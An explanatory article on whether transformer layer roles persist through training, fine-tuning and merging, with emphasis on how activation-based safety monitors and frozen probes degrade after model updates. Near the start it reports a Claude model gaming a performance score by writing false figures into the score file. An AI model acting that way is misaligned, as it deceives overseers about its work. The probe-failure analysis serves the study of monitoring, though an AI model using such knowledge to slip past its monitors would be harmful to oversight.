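# Do the Roles of Early and Late Transformer Layers Stay the Same Through Training, Fine-Tuning and Merging?

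## What do the early, middle and late layers of a transformer do?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current large language model. It processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Roughly speaking, the early layers combine word fragments into words, the middle layers build a representation of what the text is about, and the late layers determine which word comes next. Researchers found this pattern mostly by examining finished models. But developers keep changing a model long after its first round of training. They feed it new text, teach it to follow instructions, reward it for right answers, and sometimes blend its weights with those of other models. Whether the layers keep their roles through these changes is a separate question with practical importance.

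Whether layers keep their roles matters most to people who monitor a model by reading its internals as well as its output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example from the company's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead of changing the system. While it was typing the false figures, a tool that translates internal activity into words returned "manipulation". Developers build such a tool for one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, and it reads certain layers along certain directions in activation space. If later training moves the relevant computation to another layer, or changes the direction that represents its result, the tool will still return readings, but they may be useless.

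### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models do not receive words. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have a token to themselves, while the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cuts "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". The model turns each token into a vector, and that vector is the starting point of the residual stream: a running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is the computation inside that layer, then

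$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens through multiple heads, each with its own pattern of which tokens to draw on. The MLP transforms the vector at each position independently. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Anthropic's technical paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) explains that the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token at the bottom of the stack, and that the prediction can be read directly from it at the top.

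Because layers only add to the stream, an experimenter can delete one and the network still runs, with the stream passing through to the next layer. For the same reason, an experimenter can apply the unembedding early, for example after layer 10, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This second method is called the logit lens. Much of the evidence about what layers do comes from these two methods.

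### Four stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested four GPT-2 models and four models from the open Pythia family, with 12 to 48 layers and at most 6.9 billion parameters. In each run, they either deleted a single layer or swapped two adjacent layers. They then measured, on a million tokens of ordinary text, how often the top-ranked next token stayed the same as in the intact model and how far the whole probability distribution moved.

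With no retraining, the damaged models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 predictions, and models with more layers kept more of them. The effect depended greatly on which layers were changed. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, spreading them almost evenly over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in Pythia, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions after the same swap. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, and swapping middle layers did even less, which suggests that neighbouring middle layers don't have to run in a strict order. Lad and colleagues attribute this robustness to the residual stream. Training can build many short computational paths through it that contribute to the same output, so losing one path rarely ruins the output.

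The deletion experiment alone suggests that removing the first layers damages a model more than removing middle ones, and that in some model families removing the last layers does too. Dividing the layers into four stages requires evidence from other measurements, some of which is weaker than the rest.

In the first stage, detokenization, the model merges tokens that belong to the same word or name. This stage is marked by its sensitivity to deletion and its short-range attention. Heads in the early layers put a larger share of their attention on the previous five tokens than later heads do. In the first few layers, attention also adds more to the residual stream than the MLPs do.

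The next stage, feature engineering, runs to about the halfway point. Here the model builds up properties of the text, such as facts about a person it mentions, its sentiment, and whether a statement is true. During this stage, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations, rapidly get better at recovering these properties, while the logit lens shows hardly any movement towards the final prediction. The model has the features but has not yet turned them into a guess about the next token. Lad and colleagues relied largely on earlier work by others for the probing evidence.

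That conversion begins around halfway through the model, in the prediction ensembling stage. The MLPs contribute more, the logit-lens prediction starts to approach the final one, and "prediction neurons" become common. These are MLP neurons whose output raises the probability of a particular set of tokens. "Ensembling" refers to the idea that many such neurons each contribute part of the prediction, which would explain why deleting one layer here has so little effect.

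The final few layers do residual sharpening. "Suppression neurons", which lower the probability of particular tokens, now outnumber prediction neurons, the MLPs write their largest outputs into the residual stream, and the prediction becomes more confident. Lad and colleagues also tested this by taking blocks of five layers and running each layer twice. Repeating layers in the second half of the model made the final prediction more confident than normal, and repeating those at 80–90% of depth even raised benchmark scores. The version of the paper that appeared at NeurIPS 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the stage "residual calibration". The new name fits a separate result from *Calibration Across Layers* (2025), which found that on multiple-choice exam questions, the upper layers of several open models keep adjusting the confidence of an answer after the choice itself has settled.

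### Detokenization up close

Detokenization is the most precisely described of the four stages so far. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Meta's Llama2-7B stores as a single token and split them by hand, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". This gave them a known right answer, the vector for the intact word. If the model reassembles the word properly, the vector at the last fragment should end up close to that one. They measured the closeness near the top of the network as a cosine similarity, which they call canonicity.

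Canonicity tracks the model's behaviour fairly well. The model's top next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity scores, and 24% of the time among the lowest fifth. The result can depend on where a word is split. The model gives sensible continuations such as "technology" when "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", but it predicts "raft" when the split is "advance" and "d", as though the "d" had started a new word.

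Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find where the reassembly happens, copying activations from a successful run into a failed one. The successful run contained "po" + "or" and the failed run contained "err" + "or". Both end in the same fragment, so any difference between the runs at that position must have come through attention. Copying just the attention output of layer 1 (the second block, since they count from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any depth, and pulled the failed run towards "poor". When the pairs shared their opening fragment instead, as in "folder" and "food", the same attention patch closed 1% of the gap and patching the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. So attention carries over a weak signal that identifies the earlier fragment, and the MLP then combines this signal with the current fragment. Three attention heads supply most of the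 signal.

Longer words take more layers to process, but not in proportion to their length. The model does most of this processing by layer 2 for words split into two fragments and by layer 6 for words split into six.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers involved depended on how the model represents word order. Models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), in which attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, complete most of the process within 1 to 5 layers. Models with learned absolute positions, in which each position in the text has its own learned vector, take 5 to 10. Width, total depth, parameter count, tokenizer and training text did not separate the two groups. Busigin and Pinter suspect that an attention head with access to relative distance can pick out the preceding fragment in one step, but they have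 not tested this.

An earlier paper, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), examines GPT-2's first-layer attention weights without running the model. It splits each attention score algebraically into terms that depend on the two tokens, their positions, or both. In one head, the token term for "tarian" is larger for "Liber" than for anything else in the vocabulary. Another head links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The position terms favour nearby tokens, whatever they are. Together, the terms direct attention to fragments that are both close and related. The method's main advantage is that it uses no test sentences, so their selection can't bias the result. However, it covers only attention, so it shows where the information comes from but not whether the model combines it into a word.

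The patching study needs a single-token version of every word for comparison, so it can't cover rare words, technical terms and most names, which have none. Detokenization probably matters most for these words.

A single direction in the layer 2 activations of Llama2-7B predicted whether the model would reassemble a word correctly. For words in isolation, its AUC (the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure) was 0.94. Applied unchanged to words in running text, it still reached 0.91 at that layer. In deeper layers, where context had accumulated at the same position, its accuracy fell well below that of a probe trained on running text. A direction used for monitoring can therefore become misleading a few layers after the one where it was reliable, even if the model's weights have not changed.

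### A rival account with three stages

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, divide the layers differently. They gave two instruction-trained models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the same reasoning problems in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and compared the vectors at the last token layer by layer. The vectors for two translations of the same question become more similar through the early layers, stay similar through the middle layers and diverge again near the output. Vectors for two different questions in the same language show the opposite pattern. Shao and colleagues infer that the model has a conceptualization stage that removes the language, a reasoning stage that works on the abstract content, and a textualization stage that puts the result back into words.

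They place the end of conceptualization at the first inflection point of the curve for translated pairs. In the Llama model this comes after only two layers, about where detokenization happens in models with rotary encoding. They also divide the reasoning layers into active and idle ones. A layer is idle if it barely changes the residual stream, with a cosine similarity above 0.94 between one layer and the next.

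The similarity curves look much the same across languages and datasets, but the evidence that the stages differ in function is weaker. Shao and colleagues stored one group of layers at a time at low numerical precision and measured accuracy. On one logic benchmark, the Llama model scored 43% with its active reasoning layers degraded and 47–49% with any other group degraded. On another benchmark, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The active reasoning group is also about ten times the size of the conceptualization group, so degrading it should do more harm regardless of its role.

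The two accounts largely agree about the earliest layers and the last few, but they differ about the second half of the network. According to Lad and colleagues, the model starts turning features into predictions at around the midpoint. According to Shao and colleagues, the late-middle layers hold stable, language-independent content, much of it idle, and the model converts it back into words only near the end. Part of this disagreement may come from the measurements used. A small change in the angle of a large vector can look like idleness on a cosine measure and still shift the prediction, because the unembedding is sensitive to particular directions. The models also differ, since Lad and colleagues studied small base models from 2019 to 2023 and Shao and colleagues studied newer instruction-trained ones.

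Anthropic's measurements on its Claude models are closer to the three-stage picture. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a refinement of the logit lens that estimates, for each layer, which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce at any later point. This measure divides the layers into an early "sensory" block covering the first third, a long middle "workspace", and a short "motor" block just before the output, where the readings switch abruptly to the next token. The early block's empty readings could just mean that the lens fails there, as the paper acknowledges, so it also reports a test that doesn't use the lens. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend, but from about a third of the way up, they switched sharply from one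 country to the other. The lower boundary, at least, is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the lens.

### How firm the boundaries are

None of these divisions has sharp boundaries. Lad and colleagues state that theirs are approximate and that a single layer can take part in more than one stage. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) presents the four stages alongside another division into mixing, compression and refinement. The number of stages depends partly on what the researcher measures, and none of the labels is a fixed property of a particular layer.

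The boundaries between stages also differ between model families. Shao and colleagues found a band of idle layers in Llama-3-8B, but on some datasets they found none in Qwen2-7B, where textualization directly followed active reasoning. Even small differences can matter because successive steps may be close together. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) found that, on arithmetic word problems, Llama-3.3-70B has a plan of the necessary operations by 45% of its depth and fills in the numbers by 50%. A monitor that reads the layer at half depth could therefore capture a different step in another model. Less conventional architectures differ more. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that in looped transformers, which run one block of layers several times, the stages often repeat inside every loop.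 Transformers for tabular data depend less on their first layer, according to *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), because strong features already exist before it.

The attention shares, neuron counts and similarity curves are also averages over many tokens or prompts, and the model may process an individual token quite differently. A name that the model must recall from its stored knowledge and a comma that it could predict from grammar alone both go into the same average. Someone building a monitor to catch one rare kind of thought can use the layers' average roles to decide where to look first, but still has to check the chosen layer on the relevant cases.

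### The steps of training

Every one of these measurements describes a model as it stood at one moment. Between its first training run and its release a model usually goes through several further steps, and the ones that turn a next-token predictor into an assistant go by the collective name of post-training. Developers skip some steps and repeat others, but the usual order is this:

1. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model.
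2. Continued pretraining carries on in the same way with raw text from a new source, usually a specialist field or another language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts together with the desired answers.
4. Preference training uses judgements about which of several answers is better, either by way of a learned reward (RLHF) or without one (DPO).
5. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model whenever its answer to a checkable problem, such as a sum or a programming task, is right.
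6. Distillation fine-tunes the model on text that a stronger model wrote, and for smaller models it often takes the place of reinforcement learning.
7. Merging builds one model from the weights of several, by averaging them or by taking different layers from each.

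## How can one tell whether a layer's role has changed?

Training, fine-tuning and merging all change a model's weights, but whether a layer still has the same role depends on what "the same role" means. It can refer to *location* (which layers do a job), *mechanism* (how they compute the result), or *direction* (the line in activation space along which they write the result into the residual stream). A monitor that reads activations depends most heavily on direction, but several of the most common measures of role change don't respond to a change in direction.

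### Each can change while the others hold

A change of direction alone is possible in principle for any transformer. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this while developing a method for shrinking models. Take an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates activation space and preserves all lengths and angles. Rotate the initial token vectors by $Q$, rotate everything each layer writes by $Q$, and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from the stream:

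$$\tilde W_{\text{embed}} = W_{\text{embed}}Q,\quad \tilde W_{\text{in}} = Q^\top W_{\text{in}},\quad \tilde W_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}}Q,\quad \tilde W_{\text{unembed}} = Q^\top W_{\text{unembed}}.$$

Before each layer reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length. A rotation doesn't change length, so it doesn't interfere with this rescaling, and the new model gives exactly the same output as the old one for every input. All the layers do the same jobs in the same way, but a probe built for the original model now measures the wrong direction. The rescaling step usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that these gains must first be moved into the neighbouring weights, because stretching the coordinates separately and then rotating them gives a different result from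 rotating them first. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a perfect rotation, but the theorem shows that identical behaviour is no evidence of identical directions.

Location can also change alone. When Lad and colleagues swapped two neighbouring middle layers, each layer kept its weights and the directions it writes along, and only its position changed. The model's predictions mostly stayed the same. Training can do something similar to attention heads. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through pretraining and tested them on sentences that introduce John and Mary and stop just before naming the person John hands a drink to, who should be Mary. Some heads stopped doing their part of this task and others took it over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A replacement head may be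 in the same layer as the old one, so this is weaker evidence about layers than about heads.

As an example of a change in mechanism, suppose a layer marks requests as dangerous whenever they contain words like "kill". Further training could teach it to take account of what the person is asking for, while still writing the result along the same direction. The two versions would give the same result on most requests but differ on "How can I kill a Python process?", a prompt from XSTest, a test set whose harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words.

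### Comparing weights and activations

The cheapest comparison doesn't require running the model. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix before training and $W'$ the same matrix afterwards, the relative weight change is

$$\frac{\lVert W' - W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, uses this ratio, and in one control condition holds it equal across layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, leave out the division and add up the change over each layer's attention matrices. Their version ignores the MLPs, and it tends to be larger wherever the weights were large to begin with.

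Measuring weight change shows where training altered the model, but not whether a layer's role changed in any of the three senses. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the relative weight change is about 1.4, as large as if the matrix had been replaced with an unrelated one of the same size, yet the output is identical. A small change can also have a large effect if it is in a direction that later layers depend on.

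Most studies therefore compare activations. The researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through both checkpoints and stores one layer's activations as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with the mean of each column subtracted. The usual score is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose:

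$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

For each checkpoint, the table $XX^\top$ holds the dot product of every input's activation with every other's, which shows which inputs the layer represents as similar. CKA measures how well the two checkpoints' tables agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for tables that are identical up to scale. Rotating the activations doesn't change the table, since $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$, so CKA is 1 when the checkpoints' activations differ only by a rotation.

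Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity score that does not depend on the axes a network uses. Nothing makes two separately trained networks use the same axes, so a score that depended on them would make almost all such networks look different. But they did not want the score to ignore every invertible linear transformation, because such a score cannot distinguish one representation from another once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs.

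Procrustes distance starts from a different question: after the best possible rotation, how far apart are the two sets of activations?

$$d(X,Y)^2=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. With both matrices scaled to norm 1, the distance runs from 0 to $\sqrt2$. It ignores rotation just as CKA does. However, the calculation also produces the best-fitting $Q$, which a researcher can inspect to see how the space has turned.

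A layer can lose useful information while its CKA score stays high. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, starting with those along which the activations vary least. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two models trained from different random starting weights. With CKA, the change became detectable only after 97% of the components were gone. By then the accuracy of a probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance did somewhat better, with the change becoming detectable at about 85% of components deleted and 70% accuracy. This is a problem for monitoring rare properties, because a property that accounts for little of the variation in a layer could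 disappear without much effect on either score.

CKA can also be misleadingly low. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which moving a single example took the CKA of two identical representations almost to zero, while the classes remained as separable as before. With few inputs and many dimensions, the score can instead be too high. Each activation's dot product with itself is then much larger than its dot products with the rest, so even unrelated tables look alike and the score moves towards 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) aims to remove this bias. Zhao and colleagues give the uncorrected formula and use 1,000 inputs on models that are mostly several thousand dimensions wide, so their highest scores may be slightly too high.

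Zhao and colleagues also report two measures that do respond to rotation: the average cosine similarity between an input's activations in the two checkpoints, and the distance between the two mean activations. These also need care, because a few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate a cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts in a base model and its distilled successor. Without rescaling the coordinates, the cosine for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts.

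### How much difference is ordinary?

None of these scores has a natural threshold for deciding that a layer's role has changed. Two training runs that differ only in random seed also end up with different weights and activations, so a researcher needs to know how large that difference is before attributing a change to the training method.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) show how much this control can matter in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*. They trained a French encoder, a model that reads text in both directions, on biomedical documents. One version learned by filling in masked words throughout, while another spent most of its training predicting the next word before returning to masked words. Measured as 1 − CKA, the two versions differed by 56.5%. In the control, two masked-word runs on the same data in the same order, but with different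 seeds, differed by 49.7%, so changing the seed alone made almost as large a difference as changing the training objective.

The average conceals a clear pattern by depth. For each layer, they divided the difference between the objectives by the difference between the seeds:

$$r_\ell=\frac{1-\text{CKA}(\text{next-word}_\ell,\ \text{masked}^{s_1}_\ell)}{1-\text{CKA}(\text{masked}^{s_2}_\ell,\ \text{masked}^{s_1}_\ell)}.$$

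In layers 0–7 the ratio was between 5 and 44. In the deeper layers it was close to 1, so although those layers had changed a great deal, the change was no greater than a new seed would have caused. A ratio like this can be large simply because the denominator is tiny, so it should be read alongside the raw differences, which were also large in the early layers.

The control has to match the comparison. Ding and colleagues used models pretrained from different random weights. That is a sensible baseline for comparing two independently trained networks, but it is far too lenient for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, because those two share a starting point. The fair control there is to repeat the same fine-tuning from the same checkpoint with another seed. This is practical for a small fine-tuning run, but outsiders usually can't do it for a released commercial model, because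 they have only one final checkpoint and not the training data.

### Removing layers one at a time

Similarity scores describe a layer's activations without testing whether the model needs that layer. An ablation profile does test this. Let $\text{acc}(M)$ be the intact model's accuracy on a task and $\text{acc}(M_{\setminus\ell})$ its accuracy without layer $\ell$. The profile is the set of drops

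$$D_\ell=\text{acc}(M)-\text{acc}(M_{\setminus\ell})\qquad\text{for } \ell=1,\dots,L.$$

If the largest drops fall at the same layers before and after training, the location of the job has probably stayed the same.

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, made such profiles for two model families, each with a base model and three post-trained versions. They set all the attention and MLP weights to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. In the Qwen family, removing layer 23 sharply reduced accuracy in all the versions. But a profile depends on the task. When the same models were tested on a general-knowledge quiz, no single layer's removal caused a comparable drop in accuracy.

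Layer 23 could compute something quite different after training and still be critical for mathematics. The stable profiles alone therefore can't support Nepal and colleagues' inference that the mechanisms of mathematical reasoning are stable as well. A profile can also understate a layer's contribution to a task when another layer can produce the same result.

Zeroing a layer has a more basic problem. Later layers were trained on a residual stream that always contained that layer's contribution, including whatever it writes regardless of the input. Without that contribution, the stream is unlike any in training, so the resulting errors may have little to do with the information the layer carried. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish "deletion", the loss of information about the input, from "spoofing", the harm caused by the replacement value itself.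 Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one or push later activations into an incoherent state.

To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x;a)$ is the model's output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures how far this departs from the intact model's output. A constant carries no information about the input, so deletion is still complete. Anything that zeroing adds to the damage must be spoofing. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, the damage from the best constant was only 11.1% of the damage from zeroing for the median component. These components were single heads and MLPs, and the share for whole layers may differ, but it would be surprising if removing more of the stream at once caused less of this problem.

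Spoofing especially complicates comparisons between checkpoints. If fine-tuning makes late layers more tolerant of odd inputs, removing a middle layer will do less damage, so that layer will appear less important even though it does the same thing as before. Without layer 23, Qwen made arithmetic errors but still wrote fluently, which is some evidence against a general breakdown. However, spoofing that affects only arithmetic could also explain this result.

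Two gentler replacements are mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation, which substitutes its output on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both keep the model closer to its usual activations and remove only what varies across the chosen inputs. The choice of inputs therefore changes what the experiment removes. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the discarded ones were set to zero rather than to their means. A simple precaution is to repeat the experiment with another replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does by rerunning its main tests with means instead of zeros.

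Testing mechanism requires a finer intervention. Tigges and colleagues look for a circuit, the smallest set of heads, MLPs and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. They run the model on the sentence whose answer is "Mary", but feed every connection outside the circuit with activations from a paired sentence whose answer is "John". If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit is sufficient for the task. Comparing circuits across checkpoints, and checking what each head in them does, comes closest to a direct test of mechanism. This method works best on narrow tasks with neatly paired sentences, and there is still no definitive way to confirm that a circuit is complete.

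### Reading a layer with a probe

A linear probe scores an activation $x$ as $w\cdot x+b$, with the weights $w$ and offset $b$ learned from labelled examples. There are two ways to use a probe after a model update, and they test different things.

A refitted probe is trained from scratch on the updated checkpoint. High accuracy means that the information is present in linear form at that layer, whatever its direction. It doesn't mean that the model uses the information, which Tigges and colleagues name as a weakness of probing compared with circuits. It also doesn't show which layer produced the information, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers have written. If layer 8 starts producing the information instead of layer 12, a refitted probe at layer 12 will do as well as before. Detecting this change requires probes at every layer, to see where accuracy first rises.

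A frozen probe is trained on the old checkpoint and applied unchanged to the new one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, defines its loss precisely. Write $\phi^M_\ell(x)$ for the activation of model $M$ after layer $\ell$ on input $x$, and $h$ for a probe trained on those activations. If the update turns $M$ into $M'$, the change is

$$\Delta\text{AUC}=\text{AUC}\big(h\circ\phi^{M'}_\ell\big)-\text{AUC}\big(h\circ\phi^{M}_\ell\big),$$

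with both terms measured on the same held-out examples. The two models need the same architecture and compatible tokenizers, or "layer 12" would not mean the same thing in both. Duan counts a fall of 0.05 as serious and an AUC below 0.70 as unusable. He also applied the seed control here, training three versions of one fine-tuned model with different seeds, and the median change in AUC varied between them by at most 0.024.

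The two probes are most informative together. If the frozen probe fails but the refitted one succeeds, the layer still contains the information but encodes it in a different direction. In Duan's tests, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. If both probes fail, the layer either no longer contains the information or no longer encodes it linearly.

A frozen probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector $w$, so activations can shift any distance at right angles to $w$ without changing the score. The probe therefore directly tests whether an old monitor still works on the chosen examples, but it can miss large changes in the representation as a whole.

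The next table gives each measure's expected result in three idealised cases. In the middle case, the job moves up one layer and its output keeps the same direction.

| Measure at the original layer | Only direction changes | Only location changes | Only mechanism changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change | can be very large | large | any size |
| CKA or Procrustes distance | no change | less similar | little or no change |
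| Ablation profile | no change | largest drop moves up one layer | little or no change |
| Refitted probe | no change | accuracy falls | little or no change |
| Frozen probe | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | little or no change |

### A worked example: turning the representation by 30 degrees

Suppose harmful and harmless requests form two round clouds in activation space, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their means are 4 apart. The best linear probe has its weights along the line joining the means, so each class's scores follow a bell curve, and the centers of the two curves are 4 standard deviations apart.

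This separation, $d$, determines the AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores is normally distributed with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. For $d=4$, the AUC is 0.998. To limit false positives to 1%, the operator sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. The probe then catches $\Phi(4-2.33)$, or about 95%, of harmful requests.

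If the whole representation now rotates by an angle $\theta$ around the midpoint between the clouds, in a plane that contains the line joining them, CKA is still 1 and Procrustes distance is still 0. A refitted probe loses no accuracy, since the clouds are as far apart as before. The frozen probe still reads along the old line, where the distance between the means has shrunk to $4\cos\theta$ but the spread is unchanged because the clouds are round. Tsatsos derives the same cosine rule as a reference point for real models.

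| Rotation | Separation along the frozen probe | AUC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 30° | 3.46 | 0.993 | 87% |
| 45° | 2.83 | 0.977 | 69% |
| 60° | 2.00 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 75° | 1.04 | 0.768 | 10% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.500 | 1% |

At 30 degrees of rotation, the frozen probe's AUC has fallen by only 0.005, which most evaluators would dismiss as noise, but the share of harmful requests it misses has risen from about 5% to 13%. At 90 degrees the probe does no better than chance, even though all the information is still present.

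The average cosine between old and new activations would not reveal this. If the layer has 1,000 dimensions and the rotation affects two of them, the cosine after a 30-degree rotation is still about 0.999.

Real activations aren't spread evenly in all directions, so the cosine rule is only a rough guide. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17 to 35 degrees between base models and their successors, with little effect on AUC.

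The figures in the last column of the table also assume that the threshold is reset after the update to keep false positives at 1%. If the operator keeps the old threshold, then at 30 degrees false positives double to about 2%, because the harmless cloud has moved closer to the threshold, and the probe catches 92% of harmful requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports the same kind of problem in released models, where harmless updates changed the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold but hardly changed AUC. AUC depends only on how the scores rank, so an update that raised every score by the same amount would leave AUC unchanged but could cause many more false positives.

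## When in pretraining do the roles form, and do they then settle?

Before pretraining, a transformer's weights are random and only position distinguishes layer 3 from layer 20, so the division of labour by depth must develop during pretraining. Outsiders can follow this development in the few model families whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints, mainly Pythia, OLMo, Amber and the multilingual BLOOM. The studies below follow the training of models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether today's largest models develop on the same schedule.

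### The layers start out alike

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, trained a probe at every layer of BLOOM-560M to identify a sentence's language from the activation at one random token. After 1,000 training steps, the probe did well at every layer and slightly better towards the top. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% at the first layer. It rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then returned to its earlier level by the last layer. This fits the language-independent middle stage that Shao and colleagues describe. Most of the difference between layers appeared after step 100,000, so this part of the pattern was still forming a quarter of the way through the period studied.

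*Logic Before Language* (2026) finds a similar pattern when it uses CKA to compare the layers of a single model with one another. Many pairs of layers are highly similar at early checkpoints, but at later ones the layers form blocks and are less similar between blocks than within them. The first training data can have a lasting effect on this structure. A model trained on formal logical derivations before any ordinary language still had different middle layers from a language-only model after 108.6 billion tokens.

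### How much the layers depend on one another

Layers that do different things could still work independently. For example, layer 12 might add the same vector to the residual stream whether or not layer 11 had run. Depth gives a model several steps of computation only if later layers use earlier layers' outputs. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) measures how much they do.

If layer $i$ adds its update $f_i(h)$ to the stream $h$ and layer $j$ runs next, the stream becomes

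$$h+f_i(h)+f_j\big(h+f_i(h)\big).$$

Without layer $i$, layer $j$ would have written $f_j(h)$. The interaction between them is the difference that layer $i$ makes to layer $j$'s update:

$$\delta_{ij}(h)=f_j\big(h+f_i(h)\big)-f_j(h).$$

It is zero if layer $j$ writes the same thing either way. To extend the idea to more layers, let $F^S(h)$ be the stream after running only the layers in the set $S$, in their usual order. The two-layer interaction is then

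$$\delta_{ij}(h)=F^{\{i,j\}}(h)-F^{\{i\}}(h)-F^{\{j\}}(h)+h,$$

because all the other terms cancel. For three layers, one starts with the result of running all three, subtracts the result for each pair, adds back the result for each single layer, and subtracts the untouched input. For any set of layers $T$, the rule is

$$U_T(h)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}F^S(h).$$

The remainder is the part of the result that appears only when every layer in $T$ runs. The calculation takes $2^k$ runs for $k$ layers, and Kim and Lim use at most six layers. They divide the length of $U_T$ by the length of the update that the last layer in the set actually writes. The resulting score can exceed 1 and is not a percentage.

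They applied this to every window of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models, using Wikipedia text. The table gives the scores at the first and last checkpoints measured. The growth ratios come from unrounded scores.

| Model | Two layers: first → last | Growth | Six layers: first → last | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 1.76 | 0.02 → 0.98 | 47.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 → 0.69 | 1.62 | 0.06 → 1.38 | 23.6 |
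| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 → 0.58 | 1.66 | 0.02 → 1.23 | 60.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.30 → 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.02 → 0.81 | 52.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 1.80 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 64.4 |
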